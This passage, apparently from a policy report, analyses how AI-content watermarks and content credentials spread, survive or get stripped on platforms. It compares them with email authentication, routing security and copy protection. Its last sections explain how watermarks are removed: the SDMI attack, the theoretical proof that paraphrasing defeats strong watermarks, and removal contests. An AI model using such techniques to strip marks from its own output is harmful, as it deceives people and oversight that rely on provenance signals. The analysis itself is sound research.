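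With DMARC, the bank also publishes a policy for messages that fail. The policy can be "none", which requests no action; "quarantine", which sends them to the spam folder; or "reject". A "reject" policy solves the problem Bob had with Alice's unsigned messages, because it lets her domain's owner announce publicly that all its genuine mail is authenticated.

Engineers published the specifications for SPF and DKIM in 2006 and 2007, and a group of large email companies announced DMARC in 2012. Eleven years later, only 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains had a valid DMARC record, according to EasyDMARC (2026), which sells DMARC services. Setting up DMARC was tedious because a company had to find every outside service that sent mail in its name, such as its payroll and newsletter providers. A mistake under a strict policy could also block genuine messages.

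Google then announced that from 2024 anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). Yahoo introduced the same policy. Google enforced the rule in stages, starting with temporary delays and error codes that identified the missing requirement. MediaPost reported in April 2024 that Google was about to start rejecting a percentage of non-compliant mail. Microsoft's consumer mail services began rejecting non-compliant mail from bulk senders in May 2025, and Gmail tightened its enforcement that November, according to DMARC Report.

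Senders responded quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's count of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a 65% drop. The share of top domains with a DMARC record reached 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Valimail and EasyDMARC both profit from DMARC adoption, but Google's figures come from its own mail system, and the timing is hard to explain without the new rules.

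But many senders did only what the rules required. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept a policy of "none", as DMARCguard points out. Berezin (2026) found DMARC records on 458,467 of the top million domains, but only 46.9% of those, about 215,000, had a policy that fully quarantined or rejected failing mail. Websites had similarly done the minimum to satisfy Internet Explorer's P3P check.

Berezin also describes how hard it has become for small, independent mail servers to get the largest providers to accept their messages. Companies that can make a mark universal can also disadvantage legitimate senders outside their systems.

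### Internet routes and domain names

Two schemes for securing the internet's basic infrastructure show why one technically sound mark becomes widely adopted while adoption of another stalls. The first protects routing, in which networks tell one another which internet addresses they can reach. For decades, a network could announce someone else's addresses and receive their traffic. Pakistan Telecom accidentally took YouTube offline around the world this way in 2008.

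Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block of internet addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce that block. The regional registries that allocate addresses introduced RPKI in 2011, and by May 2024 signed statements covered more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and more widely used version of internet addressing. Address holders could usually sign through a registry's website, without new equipment.

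A route check returns valid, invalid or not found. Networks typically discard invalid routes but accept "not found" routes, for which nobody has signed a statement. AT&T began discarding invalid routes from other networks in 2019, and many other large carriers followed. After that, an address holder who signed got immediate protection, because a false announcement of those addresses could no longer travel far. In terms of the critical-mass model, a few carriers had raised the benefit for an address holder who joined alone. They could do this with little disruption because they could still accept unsigned routes.

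DNSSEC, the other scheme, adds signatures to the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into internet addresses. The system's operators signed its root in 2010 and the .com registry followed in 2011, but more than a decade later only around one in twenty .com domains had signatures. Major browsers did not require them, and HTTPS already protected visitors against much of the damage from a forged address. A domain owner therefore gained little from signing and risked making the site unreachable through a mistake with the keys. The workplace messaging company Slack had such an outage in 2021.

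DNSSEC spread much further in the Netherlands and Sweden, where the national registries gave discounts to the companies that sell domain names if they signed their customers' domains. Those companies could sign domains in bulk without involving each owner, and more than half of .nl domains eventually had signatures. The technology was the same as for .com, but the discounts gave the companies a reason to deploy it.

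### Banknotes and colour printers

Some marks spread without users knowing about them. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings called the EURion constellation. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified it in 2002 after a colour copier would not copy a note. In 2003, Adobe added a separate banknote detector to Photoshop. A group of central banks had developed the detector and supplied it to manufacturers, who adopted it voluntarily.

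Central banks control every genuine banknote, and a few manufacturers supply most copiers and professional image software, so an agreement between the banks and the manufacturers was enough. The manufacturers had little to gain from customers who copied money, and good reason to stay on good terms with governments.

We do not know how much counterfeiting the detectors prevented. Inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the counterfeit dollars that the US Secret Service recovered in 2013, up from less than 1% in 1995, but printers also became far better and cheaper over that period.

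Many colour laser printers also mark their output with a grid of tiny yellow dots. The dots appear on every page and encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time. Xerox developed such a code in the 1980s to ease fears that its machines would help counterfeiters, and other manufacturers adopted similar ones. EFF decoded one of Xerox's patterns in 2005. Few buyers knew about the dots, so manufacturers did not lose customers to unmarked rivals.

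Tracking dots are the closest of these schemes to an AI watermark, because the manufacturer adds an invisible mark that the user didn't request. But AI companies now have to disclose their marks, as Anthropic did, and customers can object. People can also download an open-weight image model and run it without a watermark, while they depend on manufacturers for colour laser printers.

### Matching known copies

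PhotoDNA and Content ID use fingerprints rather than marks, so they need no cooperation from the uploader.

Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. The software divides a greyscale version of a picture into a grid and summarises how brightness changes within each cell. The summary changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, so a platform can still match it. Companies had a strong reason of their own to keep such images off their services, and Microsoft gave them the software for free.

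In 2024, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for these cases, received 20.5 million reports containing 62.9 million files. These totals include PhotoDNA matches as well as material that companies found with other tools or through users' complaints. There is no overall dispute rate for PhotoDNA matches, because each company handles its own appeals.

YouTube launched Content ID in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion over copyright infringement. Copyright holders supply reference recordings, and YouTube compares every upload with them. When the software finds a match, the copyright holder can block the video, track its audience or collect its advertising revenue. Most choose the revenue, so both they and YouTube earn money from uploads that had exposed YouTube to lawsuits.

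YouTube's Content ID made about 2.2 billion claims in 2024, and uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them. YouTube reported more detail for the first half of 2021, when uploaders disputed 3.7 million of 722 million claims, or 0.5%. Uploaders won 60% of those disputes, so at least 2.2 million claims were withdrawn or overturned. The number of mistaken claims is probably higher, because some uploaders don't notice a claim or decide a dispute isn't worth the trouble.

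Fingerprints are much less useful for a newly generated image, because nobody has added it to a database. For them to work, AI companies would have to fingerprint every output and share the results. Google alone has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). Even if the chance of two unrelated pictures matching by accident were one in a trillion, an ordinary photograph compared with 100 billion fingerprints would have about a 10% chance of a false match.

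### Why some gatekeepers succeeded

The successful schemes depended on gatekeepers, which are companies or bodies that handle most of the traffic and can refuse or downgrade anything unmarked. They had their own reasons to act. Mail providers bear the cost of spam and lose users when fraud reaches their inboxes. Browser makers want people to feel safe online, and YouTube needed to settle its conflict with the media industry. Each could benefit before everyone else joined.

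A gatekeeper's support is not enough by itself to make a standard universal. Microsoft supported PICS, P3P and S/MIME, and none became universal. Automatic deployment seems to have mattered most. Hosting companies could turn on HTTPS for all their customers, and printer manufacturers added tracking dots at the factory.

Penalties for leaving content unmarked mattered most where adding the mark still took effort. HTTPS was already growing fast before Chrome began warning users about all HTTP sites, while DMARC grew slowly until Google and Yahoo threatened to reject senders' mail. RPKI spread even though networks still accepted unsigned routes. A gatekeeper for AI content may therefore need a severe penalty only if it can't make marking automatic.

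### Who could do this for AI content

Google comes closest to being such a gatekeeper. It generates images with its own models, owns SynthID and runs a search engine, a browser, a phone operating system and YouTube. Google (2026) announced in May that it would bring checks for SynthID and content credentials to Search and Chrome. OpenAI, the Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs agreed to use SynthID, which the chipmaker Nvidia had adopted a year earlier. The National (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said it was crucial for other companies to adopt it. Each new adopter makes Google's checks more useful to Google's users, so Google has a reason to give the technology to competitors.

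OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's side of the arrangement. OpenAI had been attaching content credentials to images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced that it had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which makes its credentials easier for platforms to recognise. It also announced that it was adding the SynthID watermark to its images, and it extended the watermark to audio in July.

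OpenAI also released a public tool that checks images for both marks, but at launch it covered only OpenAI's own output. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* says the agreement puts SynthID in a major rival's products for the first time but does nothing about images from less scrupulous sources. Still, with this agreement, a smaller AI company that wants to mark its images no longer has to guess which technologies the largest companies will use.

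Social networks could have more influence, because they decide how many people see a picture. Meta and Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, the year TikTok became the first social network to support content credentials, according to Adobe (2024). TikTok joined the committee in July 2026. By then, TikTok had labeled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026). That total combines credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations, so it doesn't show how many items arrived with a working credential. Committee members have a say in the standard, but membership doesn't oblige them to restrict unmarked content. Audits of how platforms treat marked content are also less encouraging than the platforms' announcements.

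### Phones and cameras

Signing photos in the camera is the part of the system most like HTTPS, because honest photographers want the mark, but it has been the slowest part to become automatic. Leica shipped the first camera with content credentials in 2023, according to Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026), and Sony and Nikon have added support to some professional models.

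In 2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* found that almost no photographs published online carried Content Credentials. Camera makers told PetaPixel that they were waiting for news publishers to adopt the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, so they didn't help people prove that an ordinary photograph was real.

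Google's Pixel 10, released in 2025, went further by adding credentials to every JPEG taken with its own camera app. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* says the phone brought provenance to millions of people. But Pixels make up only a small share of the world's phones, so a change by Apple or Samsung would matter much more.

Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. The user switches the camera into a special mode, and the sensor signs the raw data before any processing. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure. If the user wants a viewable copy, Apple's servers check the signatures, process the raw data as little as possible and sign the result. The user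 can then compare this signed copy with an edited version of the same photograph.

Gregory, who has worked on trusted cameras for human rights groups for more than a decade, considers Apple Reference Image the most reliable capture method yet. Every finished image has the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. Apple can revoke all images from a sensor whose output stops looking physically plausible. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the possibility of photographing a screen. Gregory says Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for this.

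The design is strong, but it does little for adoption. Reference Image works only on the two Pro models, and users have to select it before taking a picture. People will probably use it when they expect a dispute and forget about it otherwise. Reference Image also moves trust from C2PA's shared list of signers to Apple, so platforms may have to support another system. Apple plans to add SynthID to most edited images later in 2026, which aligns it with Google and OpenAI on watermarks but not on camera signatures (Apple, 2026).

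### Can platforms penalise unmarked photographs?

The comparison with Google's role in email may not hold for any of these companies, because no platform can penalise unmarked files while most real photographs are unmarked. The penalty would fall mainly on innocent people.

Suppose a platform puts an AI warning on every unmarked picture. Suppose also that 700 of 1,000 uploaded pictures are real photographs, 300 come from AI, and 80% of the AI images carry a mark. If only 5% of the photographs have a camera credential, 665 photographs and 60 AI images are unmarked, so 92% of the warnings would be wrong. If 90% of the photographs had credentials, 54% of the warnings would still be wrong. That share would fall to about 10% only if 99% of the photographs had credentials.

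Chrome's developers waited for similar levels. When they tested asking users for permission before opening public sites without HTTPS, the median user saw fewer than one request a week, partly because Chrome does not ask again about sites a person visits regularly. Photographs are far from this point. Even if every new phone signed its pictures by default and people replaced the oldest quarter of all phones each year, replacing them all would take four years. Pictures taken before the change would remain unsigned.

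But gatekeepers rarely penalized everyone at first. Chrome first warned about pages that requested passwords or card numbers, and Google's 2024 email rules applied to bulk senders. A platform could likewise start by requiring credentials from advertisers, who have a commercial relationship with it and can afford to change their software. Ordinary users would not have to replace their phones. According to Adobe, Google was already integrating content credentials into its advertising systems in 2024.

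A news agency could also follow the model of DMARC and RPKI and announce that it signs every photograph it publishes. A platform could then restrict unsigned pictures attributed to that agency. The platform would be applying the agency's own policy, so it would not restrict unsigned family photographs. This would work only against impersonation, because a photograph, unlike an email, does not need a sender's address, and a deceiver could leave out the agency's name.

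For AI content, penalising the tool makes more sense than penalising the file. Someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph benefits from a missing mark, and a platform often cannot tell that one is missing. But an app store can test image generators before listing them and refuse those that don't mark their output. Apple and Google control the main stores for phone apps, so the two could set this rule for a large part of the consumer market. People could still use generators that don't comply, either on the web or on their own computers.

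The objection therefore rules out a general penalty on unmarked photographs for now, but not requirements for advertisers, news agencies or AI apps. A platform that imposes such a requirement would first have to preserve the marks it receives, or it could penalise people for missing credentials that its own upload software had removed.

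## Whether a mark survives the route to the reader

Platforms began removing marks of origin from photographs long before AI companies began signing images. News agencies started testing for this in 2013, and their results help explain why AI labels go missing today.

### Photo metadata

Exif fields record the camera's settings, the date and time and, on a phone, often the location. Photographers and picture editors can add IPTC fields, named after the International Press Telecommunications Council, a consortium of news agencies and media companies. The four that the council monitors most closely are the caption, creator, copyright notice and credit line.

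Platforms have some good reasons to remove these fields. A stranger can use the location stored in a family photograph to find out where the family lives. Metadata also takes up space, and 20 kilobytes of it would add a fifth to the data a platform sends each time it serves a 100-kilobyte thumbnail.

But some of the loss may be accidental. *TrueFake* (2025) passed 60,000 images through Facebook, X and Telegram. Facebook shrank pictures wider than 720 pixels, and X shrank those wider than 1,200. Software that shrinks a picture writes a new file, which keeps the old metadata only if a developer has arranged to copy it. In a 2016 test, IPTC found that some sites kept the metadata in pictures left at their original size but lost it in pictures they rescaled. Its managing director, Michael Steidl, suggested that the sites' quality checkers might not know about the loss.

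In its first test, in 2013, IPTC found that Facebook, Twitter and Flickr deleted identifying data, according to infoDOCKET's *Facebook, Twitter Called Out for Deleting Photo Metadata* (2013). In 2016, 10 of 15 sites removed at least some metadata from downloaded pictures. Only Behance, where designers show their portfolios, did well at both keeping and displaying it.

For IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019*, testers uploaded an image with known values in many metadata fields, noted what each site displayed, then saved the image and inspected the file. Dropbox and Google Drive returned the original file. Instagram displayed none of the embedded fields, as in 2016. The free stock photo sites Unsplash, Pexels and Pixabay stripped the metadata from saved files.

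Facebook kept a few metadata fields about rights and wrote its own codes into two others. One code stayed the same even when a different user uploaded the picture again, according to IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata*. Facebook has not publicly documented their purpose, but the codes show that it could carry data through its own processing when it chose to.

A mark generally gets lost when an intermediary has no reason to carry it. Dropbox has a reason, because its customers expect to get their files back unchanged. On a social network, the photographers who care about the copyright field are a small minority of users, so the company has little reason to preserve it.

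### Signed credentials on the same route

Content credentials usually travel inside the file, as Exif fields do, but re-encoding damages the credentials more. A platform that resizes a photograph can copy the photographer's name into the new file, and it will still be correct. A copied C2PA manifest would no longer match the pixels, so the platform has to add its own signed manifest, as photo-editing software does. Similarly, an email's DKIM signature can fail when a mailing list adds a footer.

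Publishers can lose credentials on their own websites too, because the systems that store and deliver their pictures may strip metadata. A guide by IPTC (2026) notes that most delivery networks can be set to keep the metadata, but a publisher also has to sign every size of each picture its software produces.

A publisher should sometimes remove a credential. The time and place of a photograph can expose a source, and few tools can yet delete individual entries from a manifest. IPTC therefore advises news publishers to strip all credentials from a picture before publication and sign it again with only the information they are willing to vouch for. IPTC also describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design", partly because making it permanent could reduce users' control.

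Credentials remain very rare on ordinary websites. IPTC's Metawatch project, which samples images from the web and looks for manifests, had found them in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Four came from IPTC's own site and the rest from seven news outlets. OpenAI had signed six of the images, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any.

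Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes the file. Metawatch cannot show how many of the other 6,830 images once had a credential, so 0.22% measures how rarely credentials reach readers, not how often websites strip them.

A platform can also use a credential and then discard it. LinkedIn shows a "cr" pin on pictures that arrive with valid credentials, but it strips the credentials from the copy it displays. Readers can see who signed the picture but cannot check the signature with their own software, and anyone who saves the picture gets a file without the credential. Auditors therefore have to check separately whether a platform labels AI content and whether the file keeps its mark.

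### What the audits found

In October 2025, reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried a content credential, and posted it on eight platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description that viewers had to click to see.

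A single video cannot give a reliable rate, but a larger audit that month also found that platforms left most AI content unlabeled. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted AI images and videos 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only content made with its own tool.

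Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved, but the two best platforms still missed a third of the content.

The most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), covers more generators. The researchers asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street. On 21 September, they posted the resulting 17 files on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos among them on YouTube as well. After 24 hours, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

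| Platform | Share labeled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labeled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns come from different sets of tools, and a single file would shift the September figures by 6 to 13 percentage points, so the modest gains at TikTok and YouTube may mean little. Instagram's improvement probably reflects a change in its detection system, because in September it labeled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, after mostly missing those companies' images in March.

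### Why labels go missing

Many of the failures in March happened because companies put the same information in different places. IPTC publishes a standard field, Digital Source Type, for recording that an AI model made a picture. IPTC explains that Meta put it in the ordinary photo metadata, while Google and OpenAI put it in a C2PA manifest and used different versions of the specification.

LinkedIn read the manifests but ignored the ordinary field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. The test covered three generators, which explains LinkedIn's score of about two-thirds. Pinterest scored the same because it read Meta's field and OpenAI's manifests but could not interpret Google's more complex ones. Instagram apparently looked only for the ordinary field, even though its owner, Meta, sits on C2PA's steering committee.

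IPTC recommends that every AI company write the information in both places. This would take little effort, and it would have helped with Meta's images on LinkedIn and Google's on Pinterest without either platform changing anything.

Other marks reach the platform's software but not the reader. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read credentials and sometimes use them only internally. Even when a platform applies a label, people may not see it. In a sample of 10,722 posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that all of TikTok's and X's AI labels were directly visible, but only 82% of YouTube's and 60% of Instagram's were. The rest were in post descriptions, one or two clicks away.

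A file may also have lost its mark before it reaches the platform. After the September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts where they could and found that most of the original signals had disappeared. Someone who saves an AI video from one network and posts it on another will therefore often upload an unmarked file. TikTok reduces this problem by writing its AI labels into the files people download, as both ordinary metadata and a content credential, but the other platforms largely did not do this.

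Some failures have no obvious cause. TikTok says it checks for C2PA metadata, but in September it missed both OpenAI files, whose credentials a public validator could read. YouTube missed videos from OpenAI and xAI's Grok that also had readable credentials. Yet it labeled a Luma video whose only mark was a visible logo, perhaps because of an internal detection system it introduced in May.

### Outside the test conditions

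These audits began with new files from well-known generators, and the testers weren't trying to hide the files' origin. Many AI images reach a platform as screenshots or as copies from another network, so the audits probably overstate how often marks survive in ordinary use. They also cannot show how platforms treat content from tools that add no mark. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files had machine-readable marks, and the other two, both from Luma, had visible logos.

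Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for words such as "war", "police" and "storm" and examined 400 of the resulting user posts by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning synthetic content that viewers could take for real. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's AI label.

That is about half the rate in the upload test, but the researchers could not tell whether the unlabeled deepfakes had lost their marks or never had any. The figure also overstates how well marks work, because creators add some labels themselves. In the larger sample, they had applied about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

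Advertising appears to be worse. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The software flagged one in 11 Facebook and Instagram ad files from 509 brands, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use. These figures imply a sample of about 37,000 files, so even a false positive rate of 1% would produce several hundred mistaken flags. Such errors could not explain a disclosure rate close to zero, but the company benefits from alarming results, and the study does not show whether the files ever had a mark.

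Platforms have started to look for other sources of information. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X is testing an automated way to detect and tag posts that AI may have generated. *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram put more of the responsibility for labeling on creators in December. Creators' declarations can still work when an upload strips the metadata, but they rely on creators being honest.

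### Recovering a lost credential

The main technical remedy is to put a second mark in the image itself, where re-encoding is less likely to destroy it. In the simplest version, this watermark is a backup. OpenAI says it added SynthID to its images so that a signal would remain when metadata did not survive. The September downloads support this, because the signals that survived were mostly those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers could read. The evidence is limited, though, because only four of the 17 files had carried SynthID.

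A surviving watermark can show that AI made a picture, but it has no room for a full account of the picture's history. The more ambitious version is C2PA's method of using the watermark to find a stored manifest. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, describe how this would work for a reader who comes across a stripped picture on a social network:

1. A browser extension finds the watermark and extracts an identifier.
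2. It looks up the identifier in a directory, which gives the address of the repository that holds the manifest.
3. It retrieves the manifest, which includes a fingerprint of the original picture.
4. It computes a fingerprint of the picture on the screen and compares the two, in case someone has copied the watermark from another image.
5. If they match, it displays the credential beside the picture.

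Adobe also fingerprints many millions of images from its Firefly generator each day so that it can recover lost credentials. But Collomosse and Parsons consider fingerprints alone impractical for everyday browsing. The browser would have to look up every picture without metadata, most of which never had a credential, and the queries would reveal what the reader was looking at. With watermarks, the browser can search only when it detects one.

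The identifier has to be short. Adobe's open-source watermark, TrustMark, hides about 100 bits in a picture. Correcting up to four wrong bits takes 28 of them, which leaves 72 for the identifier. Those 72 bits allow about 4.7 sextillion (2^72) identifiers, ample for every picture in the world, but they are far too few to hold a manifest. In Collomosse and Parsons's benchmark, TrustMark recovered 96% of the bits on average after simulated processing. Results varied between images, so some would have had more errors than the software could correct.

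Recovering an identifier is harder than detecting that a watermark exists. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) describes a test of PixelSeal, Meta's 256-bit image watermark. Heavy JPEG compression, which resembles what platforms do to uploads, barely affected it. Strong random noise reduced the share of correct bits to 61% in the worst case. That is about 157 bits, 3.6 standard deviations above the 128 expected by chance, so a detector can still report a watermark. But with about 99 wrong bits, software could not reconstruct a 72-bit identifier.

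Parts of this system already exist. C2PA has published a list of approved watermark and fingerprint methods and a standard way to query repositories. Adobe runs a lookup service, described in its *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, and its Content Authenticity app adds a credential, a watermark and a fingerprint to a creator's work. Adobe's Chrome extension can recover the credential on websites that don't support C2PA, but only for readers who care enough to install it.

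To reach everyone else, platforms would have to look for watermarks in uploads, query the repositories and display the results. Different companies use different watermarks, and a validator that follows the C2PA specification has to check with every registered vendor. One proposal is to add a second, open watermark that identifies which company's detector to use. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials* reports a successful test with browser extensions from Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc, but the proposal is not yet part of the C2PA standard.

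Somebody also has to pay for the repositories and keep them running for as long as the pictures circulate. Young and colleagues say research is still needed on whether to put the repositories in one place or distribute them among many organisations.

So far, the evidence that credential recovery works comes from laboratory tests and demonstrations. None of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues studied lists recovery among its detection methods. A platform that removes credentials to save space has little reason to pay to recover them, since it would be cheaper to keep the original credential or to label the picture before discarding the credential. Recovery will be most useful for screenshots and for copies from platforms that neither preserve credentials nor label pictures, provided that nobody has deliberately removed the watermark as well.

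## Removing marks and forging them

Platforms mostly lose marks by accident or because nobody there has a reason to keep them. But some people want to remove marks, and others want to put a genuine mark on something false. In 2000, the music industry learned how well watermarks withstand deliberate removal.

### The music industry's public challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) was a consortium that wanted to limit the copying of digital music. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade group of US record companies, set it up with technology firms in 1999. SDMI planned to hide watermarks in recordings and have music players detect them. A player would refuse to play a song that had a watermark and showed signs of compression, because people compressed songs before trading them online.

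In September 2000, SDMI gave the public about three weeks to try to break six proposed technologies, including four watermarks. For each watermark, it published one song with and without the mark, and a second song only with the mark. Contestants had to alter the second song so that SDMI's detector found no mark but the song sounded the same. They could submit attempts to the detector online, but SDMI did not give them the software or explain how the watermarks worked.

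A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, defeated all four watermarks. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001) describes how the team learned enough about one watermark from the songs alone to find what appeared to be its patent. SDMI's secrecy had given the watermark little protection, and a real infringer would have had more information and more time. Only one other group claimed to have defeated the watermarks, according to Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings*.

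SDMI's expert listeners accepted the sound quality of the team's altered music for one of the watermarks, but people disagreed about whether the other attacks had damaged the sound too much. The team was confident that it could reduce any damage with more music to study. It gave up its claim to a small cash prize because SDMI would pay only people who promised not to discuss their findings.

The researchers planned to present their results at a workshop in April 2001. About two weeks before the workshop, Matthew Oppenheim, an RIAA executive and SDMI's secretary, wrote to Felten and copied Princeton and the workshop's organisers. In the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, he warned that publication could expose the team to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against bypassing copy protection. He added that DVD-Audio discs already used one of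 the watermarks, made by Verance.

The team withdrew the paper the day before it was due to present it. In June, EFF sued on behalf of the researchers and USENIX, an association that runs computer security conferences, to have a federal court declare that both had the right to publish, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions about Felten & USENIX v. RIAA Legal Case*. RIAA (2001) told the judge that it and SDMI had repeatedly said in public that they would not sue. The team presented the paper at a USENIX conference in August, and IT World Canada reported that Felten called this a partial victory. A judge dismissed the lawsuit that November.

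The threat delayed the paper by four months but did not get the watermarks adopted. In May 2001, SDMI's members failed to agree on any of the proposed technologies, and SDMI suspended its work. The successful attacks were probably only part of the reason, since makers of music players had little to gain from selling a player that wouldn't play some songs.

### Whether one unmarked copy is enough

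In 2002, four Microsoft engineers explained why they expected every system of this kind to fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways people share copied files, from swapping discs to file-sharing programs. They made three assumptions:

- Some users will obtain any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
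- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three hold, once one person breaks the copy protection on a work, everyone else can get the work from that person. Biddle and colleagues were especially doubtful about watermarks that players check. Buyers would prefer a player without the check, so manufacturers would include one only if the law made them. Most schemes also needed the same secret key in every player, and once someone extracted the key, it would spread through the darknet.

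Copy protection on a song can fail for everyone once a few people remove it, but removing the mark from one AI image doesn't affect the others. Suppose a million people want a song and one in 10,000 of them can remove its protection. That produces 100 unprotected copies, which file sharing can distribute to everyone else. If a million people each generate an AI image and one in 10,000 removes the mark, the other 999,900 images keep theirs.

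Coverage therefore depends mainly on what casual users do. A company that wants to recognise most of its own output can tolerate a few experts removing its marks, but a record company in 2000 could not tolerate even a few.

The darknet argument still applies to a single fake that many people see. If someone removes the mark from one fake video and five million people watch copies of it, the share of AI-generated items that carry a mark would hardly change, but the share of views that go to marked items could fall a lot.

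Biddle and colleagues distinguished systems in which one break works everywhere from systems that an attacker has to break separately on each device. This distinction also applies to tools for removing marks. An expert who builds a website for removing a watermark has to do the difficult part only once, and casual users can then use the site without knowing how it works.

Whether casual users remove a watermark will depend on how much trouble it could cause them. Someone who makes a birthday picture has no reason to remove it, but a student whose school forbids AI does, and so does a translator whose clients might misunderstand a positive detection result. Ordinary users will probably try to remove text watermarks more often than image watermarks.

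AI companies have one advantage over SDMI, which is that they can keep their keys on their own servers and check individual files on request, instead of putting a key in every customer's device. But if anyone can query the detector, attackers get the same feedback that Felten's team got from SDMI's online checker.

### The impossibility result

SDMI may have failed because it was poorly designed. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) examines whether any design could do better for AI content. It defines a watermark as strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove it without noticeably lowering the content's quality. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes, such as copying and pasting or light editing.

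"Watermarks in the Sand" proves that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker can do two things. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered answer is still as good a response to the original request, and to make small changes that often preserve quality and can together reach a wide range of good answers. The result holds even if the company keeps its key and detector secret. The attacker can also use a much weaker model than the one that produced the content.

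The proof relies on the low false positive rate that any useful watermark detector must have. If the detector reported a mark in more than a small share of all the good answers someone could give, it would often flag people who had never used the model. Most good answers are therefore unmarked. A student who wants to remove a watermark from an essay can use any essay that would get the same grade, even if it isn't a paraphrase of the original. An attacker who can move freely among good essays will almost certainly reach an unmarked one.

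Zhang and colleagues also tested the result on three published text watermarks. The attack reduced their average scores from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the usual threshold for a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts. That comparison covered only examples in which the attack had succeeded, so it doesn't show how much quality the attacker would lose on the most difficult texts.

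The assumptions have become easier to satisfy since 2023. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one, and stronger models do both better. The theorem guarantees an unmarked answer of equal quality, but removing the mark may change anything the original request left open. This limit hardly matters to a student who needs an essay, but it matters more to someone who has chosen a particular fake photograph and needs its details to stay the same.

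### Robustness tests on images and text

Public contests have produced similar results for images. At NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, contestants tried to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes two tracks of 300 images each. Contestants in one track knew which watermarking algorithms the organisers had used but not their settings, while those in the other knew nothing about the watermarks. The organisers set each detector to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

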